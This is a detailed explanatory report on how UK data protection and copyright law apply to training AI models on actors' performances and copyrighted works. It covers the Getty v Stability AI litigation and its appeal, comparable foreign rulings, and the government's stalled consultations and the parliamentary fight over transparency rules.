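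Anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them by making a subject access request. The company normally has a month to reply and usually cannot charge a fee. It must say whether it is using the person's data and provide a copy. It must also explain why it is using the data, who has received it, how long it expects to keep it and, if it did not get the data from the person, where it got it. An actor could learn from that last answer whether a clip came from a broadcaster, YouTube or a pirate site.

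A reply need not include the rest of the training set or the names of other performers in it. Since 2025 the law has also expressly required only a "reasonable and proportionate" search. This limit is a serious obstacle for an actor if the company has millions of unlabelled clips, because finding her might mean running face recognition on everybody in them. She could make the search much easier by supplying the titles of her programmes and the web addresses of known clips, but she would need some idea of what the company had taken.

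Technology companies have argued for narrower duties. In the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, a summary of consultation responses, some respondents said that describing sources in broad terms, such as "publicly-accessible information", was transparent enough. An actor would learn almost nothing from that description. Industry trade bodies also argued that data in a model is not personal data if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. They cited Article 11 of the UK GDPR, which relaxes some duties for a company that cannot identify the people in its data.

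Article 11 supports developers less than they suggest. It applies to data that is still personal, and it lets people supply extra information so that the company can identify them. The developers' argument is stronger for the model's weights than for the stored clips. A clip of the detective plainly shows an identifiable actor, but a developer can argue that billions of numbers adjusted on millions of clips contain no information about her. The developer might therefore hand over the clip, or say that it has deleted it, and disclose nothing about the model.

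### Equity's plan for mass requests

In 2025 Equity decided to use this individual right in collective bargaining. Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent* reports that Fleming planned to mobilise tens of thousands of actors to send subject access requests to technology companies and producers. He wanted partly to find out what the companies had used, and partly to "make it so hard" for them to refuse collective deals with the union that they would negotiate.

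The pressure on companies would come from the volume of requests. If 10,000 members each wrote to ten companies, the companies would owe 100,000 replies in total within a month, or up to three months for complex requests. A company could not send everyone the same letter, because each actor would be asking about different performances.

But Fleming has been open about the purpose of the requests, which could give the companies an argument for refusing them. The law lets companies reject requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In March 2026 the EU's highest court confirmed that a company can sometimes refuse even a person's first request as excessive, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data and Cyber Update* (2026). British courts may take that ruling into account but are not bound by it. The English Court of Appeal was more generous to requesters in Dawson-Damer v Taylor Wessing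 (2017), holding that a request could be valid even if the person wanted the information for a lawsuit. A company probably could not refuse an actor who really wants to know what it holds, even if she also supports the union's campaign.

Pact warned that producers could fall behind commercially without the new AI tools, but it too complained that companies do not disclose what data they use to train them. So a producer that received a request might be able to account for its own footage and scans, but not for the training data behind software it had bought.

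Equity does not appear to have published any results from the campaign or said how many members sent requests. There is no public sign that the campaign forced a developer to disclose its use of performances. About fourteen months have passed since Fleming's threat, which should be long enough for most companies to reply. But companies reply only to the person who asked, so some members may have received useful answers that are not public.

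### Enforcement by the ICO

An actor who gets a poor reply can complain to the ICO or go to court. The ICO can order a company to comply and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Equity's description of enforcement as "completely lacking" is an exaggeration for AI in general, but enforcement has achieved little for performers.

The nearest precedent is the ICO's case against Clearview AI, an American company that scraped people's pictures from the web to build a face-recognition service. The ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it found that the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal sided with the ICO in October 2025, but the case was still unresolved more than three years after the fine. Clearview used the pictures to identify people, which is a more obvious intrusion than training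 a video generator.

The ICO has had quicker results by persuasion. In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on British adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. Meta went ahead a few months later with a simpler way for users to object. That helped people with accounts, but an actor whose scene someone else had uploaded might not have received a notice or known there was anything to object to.

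In February 2026 the ICO turned to what the models produce, joining 60 other authorities in a statement about AI systems that generate realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent. According to the ICO's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), the authorities were especially concerned about harm to children. The statement imposed no fines or orders. It also concerned replicas, so it offered little to an actor who wanted to know whether her performances were in a training set.

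### Briony Monroe and Tilly Norwood

The Scottish actor Briony Monroe believes a company used her face to create Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" that caused an outcry in Hollywood in 2025. Xicoia, an AI talent studio connected with the production company Particle6, created Tilly. Monroe told STV News that she had to sit down when she first saw the character, and pointed to a medieval-themed picture on its Instagram page.

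Her evidence is a resemblance, but she told The Scotsman that the other pictures of Tilly do not look like her, according to a report by Jane Bradley for Talker News. She also thought that a scene in Tilly's showreel copied her mannerisms. Some people on social media agreed about the likeness, but others saw the better-known actor Florence Pugh, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Tilly's makers copied either actor.

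Xicoia denied using Monroe's "likeness, image, voice, or personal data" in any way, and said it had developed Tilly "entirely from scratch". That could be true even if Monroe's work contributed to Tilly. A studio can create a character by typing descriptions into an image generator that another company trained. If that company's training data included Monroe's film work, Xicoia might not have used her image itself or known that it was in the data. A subject access request to Xicoia would then reveal nothing, and Monroe would have to send one to the generator's developer.

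Monroe's legal position depends on which of these happened. If Xicoia copied a clip of her acting, she or a producer could have a claim over the recording, and she could also complain about the use of her data. If it copied a publicity photograph, the copyright would probably belong to the photographer or whoever commissioned the picture, and Monroe could complain only about the use of her data. If the resemblance is a coincidence, she has no claim under performers' rights or copyright.

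Equity approached the producer on her behalf and later sought legal advice. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement, a court case or any finding about how the character was made.

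## Is training AI on copyrighted work without permission unlawful in the UK?

A company that copies works in the UK without permission to train a commercial model is probably breaking the law. If it does all the copying abroad, UK copyright law does not apply to the training, even if the works are British. No UK court has ruled on training done in the UK. Getty Images v Stability AI looked likely to produce a ruling, but Getty could not show that any of the training had happened there.

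### The rules in the 1988 Act

If a company downloads an episode of the police drama to a computer in Manchester and uses it to train a video generator, it needs either a licence or an exception. Under the 1988 Act, only the copyright owner may copy a work or let somebody else copy it. Copying includes storing a work electronically, even for a moment, so the company has copied the episode by the time the download finishes. Copying a substantial part is enough to infringe, and a short scene can be substantial if it is important to the episode.

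One exception covers temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no economic significance of their own. Their only purpose must be to pass the work through a network or to enable a lawful use. This exception lets people read web pages without infringing copyright, since a browser has to copy a page to display it. A developer could argue that it also covers the batch of training examples held in a computer's working memory for a few seconds. The copyright owner would reply that the developer is assuming training is a lawful use, which is the point in dispute. Even if the developer won that argument, the exception would not cover the files it keeps in storage. Stability AI downloaded each picture to Amazon's servers before making temporary copies for training, according to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc &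 Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

Another exception covers text and data mining, which means copying works so that a computer can analyse them. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose, as long as the analysis is solely for non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* dates the exception to 2014 and says it does not cover work that makes a profit, even indirectly. A company could not use it to build a video generator for sale, though historians could use it to analyse 50 years of sitcoms. The 1988 Act has a matching exception for recordings of performances, so actors' rights have the same limit.

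A company might try to avoid the exception's non-commercial limit by having a university train the model. Stable Diffusion grew out of academic research in Munich and Heidelberg, and Stability supplied the computing power for the first public version. In the UK, researchers who rely on the exception cannot pass their copies to a company without the copyright owner's permission. The Act does not mention models trained on those copies. But if the company had planned from the start to sell the model, it would be hard to argue that non-commercial research was the sole purpose.

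American developers can also rely on fair use, which courts can apply to almost any kind of copying. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* points out that UK law has no equivalent. UK law allows copying without permission only for listed purposes, such as quotation, news reporting and parody, and commercial training is not one of them.

The Act is therefore fairly strict, but it applies only to copying in the UK. Treaties give a British drama copyright protection in most other countries, but each country applies its own law to copying within its territory. If the company had downloaded the episode in Virginia instead of Manchester, the owner would have to rely on American law. The company's nationality makes no difference. Stability is an English company, but it used servers abroad.

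### Does it matter that a model learns patterns?

Developers argue that a model learns general patterns from its training data and keeps no copies. An expert witness in the Getty case, Professor Brox, explained that Stable Diffusion learns how likely visual patterns are to go with particular words, and uses those probabilities to make new pictures. Brox pointed out that the weights are far too small to store the whole training set.

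Copyright law partly supports this argument because it protects the way a writer or director expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Nobody owns the idea of a detective who confesses in a parked car, so a model that has learned how such scenes usually look has taken nothing that belongs to anyone.

Rights holders reply that the developer copied the works before training the model on them. A student who photocopies textbooks has copied them, even if she throws the photocopies away and remembers only the gist. Developers often compare training to reading, but a reader does not normally have to make a copy first.

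Rights holders also dispute the claim that models keep nothing of the works they are trained on, and the extraction of a whole Harry Potter novel from one of Meta's models supports them. The experts in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise pictures too, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's.

Under UK law, the developers' argument is a much stronger defence of the finished model than of the copying done to train it. A company that does the copying abroad may only have to defend the model.

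### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty licenses photographs and video to newspapers, broadcasters and advertisers. It sued Stability in January 2023, the case went to trial in June 2025, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment that November. The table shows what had happened to each claim by then.

| Claim | What Getty alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stability copied millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion | Getty dropped it |
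| Outputs | The model produced copies of Getty's pictures | Getty dropped it |
| Database right | Stability took material from Getty's database | Getty dropped it |
| Secondary infringement | Stability brought an infringing copy, the model itself, into the UK and distributed it | Smith dismissed it |
| Trade marks | The model put Getty's watermarks on new pictures | Getty won a small part |
| Passing off | The watermarks misled the public | Smith did not decide it |

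Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that Stability had trained or developed the model in the UK. Stability had said all along that the training took place on Amazon's servers abroad. Getty still pursued the claim through weeks of evidence, then dropped it shortly before closing arguments, citing the witnesses' testimony. It dropped the outputs claim because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, and this block gave Getty most of what it could have won.

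In December 2025 Smith formally dismissed the abandoned claims. The High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) explains that she wanted the order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) says the central question "was never adjudicated", though people often cite the case as a ruling that training is lawful.

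#### Is the model an "infringing copy"?

This left Getty with secondary infringement, which is liability for importing, possessing or dealing in an infringing copy rather than making one. The rules on importing allow UK law to stop a wholesaler who brings in pirated DVDs, for example, even though it cannot punish the overseas factory that copied them. An import counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The importer must also know, or have reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy.

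Getty tried to apply this to Stable Diffusion. It argued that the model's weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have required Stability to copy Getty's pictures there. It also argued that the weights entered the country every time somebody in the UK downloaded them. Getty did not allege that the weights contained any of its pictures.

Stability first objected that the law covers only an "article", which it took to mean a physical object. Smith disagreed. Courts usually read old statutes in the light of new technology, and she saw no reason why copyright owners should lose protection because a copy was in the cloud rather than on a disk.

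Stability won on its other objection, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Both sides relied on Sony v Ball, a 2004 case about chips that let people play pirated PlayStation games. The judge in that case held that a console's memory became an infringing copy while it held data from a game, even if only for a fraction of a second. Getty took this to mean that how a thing is made determines whether it is an infringing copy. Smith thought the case helped Stability, because the memory had briefly held a copy and Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

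Getty warned that companies could escape UK law by training models abroad and importing them. Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant "infringing copy" to include something that was not a copy. Her reading gives the word "copy" its ordinary meaning but leaves the gap Getty described. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that this gap could discourage companies from developing AI in the UK, which is the opposite of what the government wants.

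#### Findings that could matter later

Smith also said what she would have decided if she was wrong about the law. Downloading the weights in the UK would count as importing them, and there may have been millions of such downloads. Stability was responsible for distributing several versions of the model and knew that the training data came from the web without the owners' consent. Its staff had predicted much the same complaint as Equity's members are now making. In an internal chat in June 2022, two months before the public release, they said people would complain about uncompensated training on their copyrighted data once they saw it as a threat to their livelihoods.

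The trial also showed how hard it can be to prove ownership. Getty could not prove that it owned two photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Brisbane. Its records listed the photographer as working since 1998 for a company that did not exist until 2006. Seven of the 14 sample licences that Smith examined were not exclusive, which weakened Getty's right to sue over other people's pictures. Ownership could be even harder to prove in a claim covering thousands of television episodes, each with its own writers, director and producers.

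Getty succeeded only on trade marks. Smith found that a few watermarks produced by early versions of Stable Diffusion infringed Getty's trade marks, but called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". There was no evidence that anyone in the UK had produced a watermark with the later versions. The trade mark finding is little help to actors, who do not usually have a registered trade mark for a model to reproduce.

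Getty has to pay 69.4% of Stability's legal costs, starting with almost £4.4 million, according to Popple and Acton (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing. Few actors could risk having to pay that much.

### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement because no court had considered the point before and "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The actors' letter began collecting signatures soon afterwards.

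Getty's main ground is that Smith added a requirement that Parliament left out. The Act defines an infringing copy by how it was made, and the definition does not state that the finished article must contain a copy. Getty also argues that Smith concentrated on the final weights and ignored how Stability developed them, that she misapplied Sony v Ball, and that she gave too little consideration to the law's purpose of protecting copyright owners.

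The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened in the appeal. Its members have an interest in the result because a company can train a music generator abroad and distribute it in the UK, as it can with an image generator.

Lawyers have disagreed about how much the appeal will cover. Mills & Reeve expected the court to consider whether Smith was right that Stable Diffusion contains no copies. Popple and Acton thought it would not, because Getty never argued that the model contains copies. The judgment supports Popple and Acton on this, since Smith recorded more than once that Getty did not make that argument.

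The appeal could still produce a ruling on training. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI* explains that if the judges accept Getty's definition, they will have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed copyright. That is close to the question Getty had to abandon at trial. But Getty could lose without the judges deciding that question. Popple and Acton expected Stability to argue again that an "article" must be a physical object, and thought the Court of Appeal might well agree.

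The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Popple and Acton expected a decision one or two months after the hearing, so it could come around the new year.

### Four cases

Suppose the police drama's production company discovers that an AI company has used the episode without a licence. The production company's legal position depends largely on what the AI company did and where it did it.

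#### A model trained in the UK

If the AI company downloaded the episode and trained its model in Manchester, it made copies in the UK. The text and data mining exception does not cover commercial training. Both points are settled, and the production company would have a strong claim if it could prove the facts.

It is not settled whether the AI company would have another defence, such as the exception for temporary copies or permission given in a website's terms of use. It is also not settled what remedies the production company could win. If the weights do not count as a copy, a court might award compensation for the downloads but let the AI company keep selling the model.

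An AI company could also infringe copyright in the UK without training the final model there. Professor Farid, another expert in the Getty case, said that developers typically keep training data on a desktop or laptop during early work. A developer in London who did this would be copying in the UK, even if the data later went to a server in America. The production company would still need evidence of that copying, which Getty did not have.

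#### A model trained abroad and downloaded in the UK

UK copyright law does not cover the training if the AI company trained its model in America. If the company then published the weights for anyone to download, distributing them in the UK is lawful under Smith's ruling, provided they have never contained a copy of the episode. The Court of Appeal could change this.

Smith did not have to decide whether a model that has memorised the episode contains a copy of it. If a court decided that it does, the model's weights would be an infringing copy even on her reasoning. Anyone who downloaded them in the UK would arguably be making another copy, and could be liable without knowing what was in them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B might be a good test case, since Meta published its weights and researchers have extracted a whole novel from it.

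#### A model trained abroad and used only online

Most people use chatbots and video generators through a website or an app, and the model's weights stay on the company's servers. If those servers are abroad, nobody has imported the model into the UK. Smith held that providing access in this way could never be secondary infringement, whatever "infringing copy" means, and Getty accepted that its own claim did not extend to Stability's online service.

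Popple and Acton point out that Stability could therefore avoid the effect of a defeat on appeal by ending downloads and keeping the online service. So even a complete victory for Getty might have little effect on the commercial services that worry actors most.

Some uncertainty remains. Popple and Acton thought Getty might find a new argument about online access. An AI company might also be importing its weights if it moved them to a British data centre, perhaps to give customers a faster service.

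#### A model that produces a recognisable scene

Suppose someone in Leeds asks a video generator for a detective confessing in a parked car and gets the drama's own scene. The output copies the film if the pictures closely match, or the script if only the lines do. This is true wherever the AI company trained the model and whether or not anyone meant to copy. The production company must show that the output came from the drama and is not a coincidence.

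The law is less clear about who made the copy. It could be the person who typed the prompt, the company that runs the generator, or both. If the generator runs in Virginia, a court would also have to decide whether the company did anything in the UK. English courts can hold a foreign online service liable if it targets the British public, as they did with the American radio service TuneIn in a case that went to the Court of Appeal in 2021. But TuneIn offered the same stations to everybody, while a video generator may make a scene for one person. Getty's outputs claim might have answered some of these questions if the court had decided it.

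### Rulings in Germany, the EU and the United States

A German court ruled on memorisation a week after Smith's judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the versions in the weights were copies. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced them.

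The German and English rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA argued, with evidence, that the models contained its members' lyrics, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not contain its pictures. The Munich decision does not bind UK courts, but it gives British copyright owners an argument to try if they can show that a model has memorised their work.

The EU's highest court is considering a case about Google's chatbot, Gemini. In November 2026 an adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the EU court or British courts. If the EU court follows it, the ruling would mainly help owners whose work appears in a model's output, so it might not help actors whose performances were used to train a model but do not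 appear in its output.

American rulings may matter more to British actors and producers than either of these, because many of the largest AI companies are American and US law applies to copying they do there. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal research company, and agreed that it had infringed copyright. Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing research tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes the dispute as the first over AI training and fair use to reach an American appeals court.

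The result looks inconsistent with Bartz v. Anthropic, in which a trial judge accepted that training on books was fair use. However, Ross had copied from a direct competitor, and its tool searched for legal material instead of writing it. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers still expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases. A studio could now argue that a video generator competes with the films its developer copied. The developer would probably cite Bartz, and American law does not yet clearly favour either side.

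### Is it theft?

Even dishonest copying is not normally theft, because theft requires an intention to deprive the owner of something permanently. In R v Lloyd (1985), a projectionist smuggled films out of a cinema for a few hours at a time so that two other men could copy them onto video. The Court of Appeal quashed the men's convictions for conspiracy to steal because the films were returned with their value intact, even though the piracy could cost the film companies a great deal of money. An AI company that downloads a film does not take the original, even temporarily.

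Copyright infringement is usually a civil wrong. The copyright owner sues, has to show that infringement is more likely than not, and can ask for compensation or a court order to stop it. Police and prosecutors are not normally involved.

Some infringement is also a crime if the person knew or had reason to believe the copies were infringing. The main offences, which carry up to ten years in prison, are aimed at commercial piracy, such as making copies for sale or putting films online for profit without permission. These offences fit training poorly because a developer makes copies for its own use.

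Possessing an infringing copy in the course of a business with a view to infringing the copyright is a lesser offence. This might cover a company that kept pirated films in the UK to copy them again for training. Nobody appears to have tried to prosecute on this basis. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the training infringed copyright, and no British civil court has decided whether it does.

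In the letter, "theft" conveys that companies took valuable work without asking, on a vast scale and for profit. That complaint can be fair whether or not they broke the law. The word does not establish that anyone committed a crime, or even that UK copyright law applied to the copying.

The signatories' other phrase, "complete disregard" for UK copyright law, has a similar weakness. A company that trained its model in Virginia may have ignored UK law, or it may have studied the law and kept its training outside the law's scope. In the second case, enforcing the present law more strictly would not help the signatories, because the company would not have broken it.

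## Why has the UK not settled the rules on AI training?

Successive governments have wanted AI companies to train models in the UK and creative businesses to keep control of their work, but nobody has found a rule that achieves both. The government announced plans in 2022 and 2024 that favoured AI developers, and dropped both after the creative industries objected. Ministers also have little evidence about what any new rule would achieve, partly because the biggest AI companies train in other countries. The 1988 Act's rules on training are therefore the same as before the 2022 plan.

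### The 2022 plan and the failed code

The government first consulted on AI and intellectual property in 2020, according to Berry and Huang of the law firm Linklaters. In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency responsible for copyright, announced a plan for a broad copyright exception for text and data mining. The exception would have let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, including to build a commercial product. Copyright owners could have charged for access, for example through a subscription, but could not have refused permission for the mining or charged extra for it. The owner of a programme that was free to watch online would therefore have had no way to charge an AI developer for mining it.

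Musicians, publishers and picture agencies objected. In February 2023 George Freeman, then the science minister, told MPs that the government would not go ahead.

Ministers then tried to get AI companies and copyright owners to agree on a voluntary code of practice. An AI company that signed it could expect copyright owners to offer a reasonable licence, and the government said it might legislate if the talks failed. The IPO's working group included the BBC, the British Library, Microsoft and Stability AI, which Getty was suing. In February 2024 the government announced that the group could not agree. A developer that believed it could train abroad without paying had little reason to promise payment in the UK. The government didn't legislate before it lost the general election that July.

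### The 2024 consultation

On 17 December 2024 the new Labour government put forward four options and said it preferred the last, a copyright exception with an opt-out. This would let developers train on works unless the owners had reserved their rights. For works online, owners would have to do this in a form that software can read, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages web crawlers should not visit. The EU already had a similar rule.

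The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) counted only the preferences of survey respondents. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the emails, which is why news reports give two sets of figures.

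| Option | What it would do | Online survey | Survey and emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Require licences in all cases, with disclosure of training data | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | Create a broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest of the four, no figure given |
| 3 | Create a broad exception with an opt-out and disclosure of training data | 3% | 3% |

People chose whether to respond, most respondents came from the creative industries, and more than 3,000 used template answers that campaigners had circulated, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review treated the result as a success for a well-coordinated campaign by famous copyright owners. But the government's preferred option had little enthusiastic support even among technology companies.

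Creators and developers disliked the opt-out for opposite reasons. Creators thought few of them would manage to use it. A screenwriter can put a notice on her own website, but not on every copy uploaded by others, such as the subtitle files on OpenSubtitles. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group for creators' organisations, said that opting out large volumes of work would be "impossible". UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected on principle, saying consent "must be obtained, never assumed".

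The opt-out would have created another problem for actors because it was for whoever held the rights. An actor who had transferred her rights to a production company would probably have had to rely on the company to opt out.

Developers worried that too many owners would opt out. OpenAI said it would need a new legal review before each training run to check for newly reserved works. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a broad exception instead. Google was willing to accept a modified opt-out alongside a separate exception for research.

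The government could not tell which side was right. Option 3 would work much like option 2 if hardly anyone opted out, and would change little if nearly everyone did.

### The fight over the data bill

While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other matters, such as digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, used the bill to propose rules for AI companies.

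Kidron's amendments of January 2025 would have required companies that ran web crawlers or general-purpose AI models with links to the UK to follow UK copyright law, wherever they did the training. The companies would also have had to identify their crawlers and disclose the works they had taken, and the ICO would have enforced these duties. The amendments would therefore have covered training abroad, which is the gap that Getty ran into ten months later.

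The Lords passed the amendments and the government removed them in the Commons. In May Kidron tried again with a narrower proposal, which would have required ministers to make regulations obliging AI companies to tell copyright owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them. She argued that owners cannot enforce their rights against a company if they don't know what it has copied. Ministers replied that they should not legislate on one part of the problem before they had finished analysing the consultation.

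On 14 May the Commons rejected the new amendment by 297 votes to 168. The government argued that enforcing it would cost public money, and the Lords cannot insist on an amendment that the Commons rejects on that ground. Kidron therefore reworded it, and the bill went back and forth between the Houses in what Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* calls drawn-out "ping-pong". The government lost all five main votes in the Lords.

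| Lords vote in 2025 | For Kidron's amendment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 |

Artists campaigned throughout. On the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of near-silent recordings made in empty studios. Its track titles spelled out the sentence "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". In May, 18 months before Equity's letter, more than 400 people, including Elton John, Dua Lipa and Ian McKellen, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to support Kidron.

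On 11 June the Lords gave way, and the bill became law on 19 June without requiring AI companies to disclose their training data. In return, the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options by 18 March 2026, as Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* explains. Section 136 of the Act, in *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, also gave ministers nine months to publish a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. They had to make proposals on issues including licensing, disclosure and enforcement, but did not have to choose an option or change the law.

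### What the government decided in March 2026

The government published both documents on the day of the deadline. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs in the UK Parliament statement *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026) that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

That is weaker than ruling out an opt-out. Earlier in 2026, a parliamentary committee had asked Kendall to follow Australia and reject a new broad exception, according to UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing. Even a firm rejection might not have lasted, because International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported that by October, leaked slides showed Australian officials testing opt-outs.

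The government also decided not to pursue option 2 "at this time". It accepted much of the argument for option 1, agreeing that greater transparency could help copyright owners assert their rights. But it declined to apply UK copyright law to models trained abroad, which would have been the biggest change under that option. It feared that AI companies would delay or withdraw their products in the UK, which would also hurt British start-ups that build on those models. For now it was willing to leave the question to the courts in the Getty case.

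Several other ideas remain undecided:

- **A narrower exception** could cover scientific research or public-interest work such as detecting harmful material online. The government suggested that it could exclude models that generate competing content, in which case a company could not use it to train a commercial video generator.
- **A levy or statutory licence** would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access, as long as they paid. India is considering a scheme of this kind. The UK government thought it would be hard to set a rate that everyone considered fair.
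- **A legal duty to disclose training data** might follow further work on best practice. The government did not say when it would decide.

The government wants to abolish the copyright that UK law gives to works a computer generates without a human author. This is one of its few definite proposals, but it concerns a different subject from AI training.

Kendall promised more work in four areas. The government would consult on digital replicas in the summer and set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, which would publish an interim report in the autumn. It would also review how creators can control their works online, including through disclosure by developers, and start a working group for independent and smaller creative organisations, but she gave no date for either.

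In *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), lawyers at Simmons & Simmons criticised the fact that five years of consultation had left the law essentially unchanged. Copyright owners had less reason to be disappointed than developers, because most owners wanted to keep the existing law, although they complained that they could not enforce it.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had sided with them earlier in March, concluding that UK copyright law was not outdated and blaming widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). The government replied on 15 May that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, was pleased that ministers no longer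 favoured the opt-out, which she called "unworkable", but wanted them to do more to help the licensing market, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

### What the government's figures show

The economic assessment that Parliament had demanded does not estimate, in pounds, the costs or benefits of any of the four options. In the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials say the evidence and the international situation were changing too quickly to do so. The document gives very large figures for the size of industries and the possible benefits of AI, but none of them measures the effect of changing copyright law.

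Officials put the output of the UK's creative industries at £146 billion in 2024 and that of the AI sector at about £12 billion. The two totals are not directly comparable, because £62 billion of the creative industries' output came from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes many AI companies. The remaining creative industries produced £84 billion, including £24 billion from film, television, radio and photography.

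Developing the most advanced models contributed only about £2 billion of the AI sector's £12 billion. Officials did not know of any company that trained such a model in a British data centre, though British staff can design a model that the company then trains elsewhere. Companies with headquarters outside the UK earned 52% of the sector's revenue.

Officials also write that the AI sector could contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. They get this range by assuming that it grows by 10% to 40% a year, as earlier technologies with many uses did. Six years of growth from 2024 gives almost exactly the same figures:

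£12 billion × 1.10⁶ ≈ £21 billion

£12 billion × 1.40⁶ ≈ £90 billion

The range is wide because the assumed growth rates are far apart. It does not show how much of the growth depends on copyright.

The largest figure, £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, is the estimated gain if businesses throughout the economy adopt AI. Most of them could get that gain from models trained abroad, which they can already use. Option 1 might put some of it at risk, but only if AI companies responded by withdrawing those models from the UK. Options 2 and 3 would not have imposed UK copyright rules on foreign training, so the figure is a poor argument for either.

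### Would strict rules drive AI companies away?

Technology companies say that existing UK law keeps AI training out of the country, and that a stricter law would also drive away finished AI products.

#### Training

OpenAI told the consultation that fair use was one of the reasons it could invest in the United States, and that companies needed similar legal certainty before spending billions of pounds in the UK. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, argued that developers would train on British works anyway and that the UK would miss the economic benefit.

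Little advanced AI training happens in the UK. British companies produced about 11% of notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. UK copyright law cannot explain the whole decline, because it was no more permissive in 2010 than it is now. The law may have become a bigger obstacle as developers began to need billions of works, but they also began to need far more computing power and electricity. Officials mention both as possible causes.

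Two comparisons between countries have a similar weakness, because neither shows what would happen if the UK changed only its copyright law. American academics found that technology and hardware companies spent 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, found more AI investment, relative to the size of the economy, in countries with flexible copyright laws. But the United States, which has fair use, also has enormous investment funds and most of the leading AI companies.

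Surveys suggest copyright is a modest obstacle for most businesses. In one survey, about a third of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad. More than 25% gave better funding or a larger market as a reason, and just over 10% mentioned regulation of any kind. The Office for National Statistics found that about 1% of businesses had delayed or avoided AI because of legal risks related to copyright.

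Public First, a research company working for Microsoft, reported a much higher figure. Among firms that already did some text and data mining, 39% said legal risks were a barrier to using more AI. The two results are compatible because Public First asked a smaller group of firms that were more likely to run into copyright law, and its figure covered legal risks in general. These firms may have a real problem, but a narrower exception might solve it without letting anyone train a video generator on British television.

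#### Products

AI companies might stop offering their products in the UK if they had to license everything they had trained on. Two think tanks disagree about how much such a requirement would affect AI use there. The Centre for British Progress predicts that full licensing would seriously damage it. The Social Market Foundation expects businesses to keep adopting AI at much the same rate whatever the UK does about copyright.

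In 2024 Meta withheld one of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. But officials have not seen companies withdraw models because of the EU's disclosure rules for AI developers, which suggests that a similar UK rule would be fairly unlikely to cause withdrawals. Option 1 is riskier because it would also require licences for training abroad.

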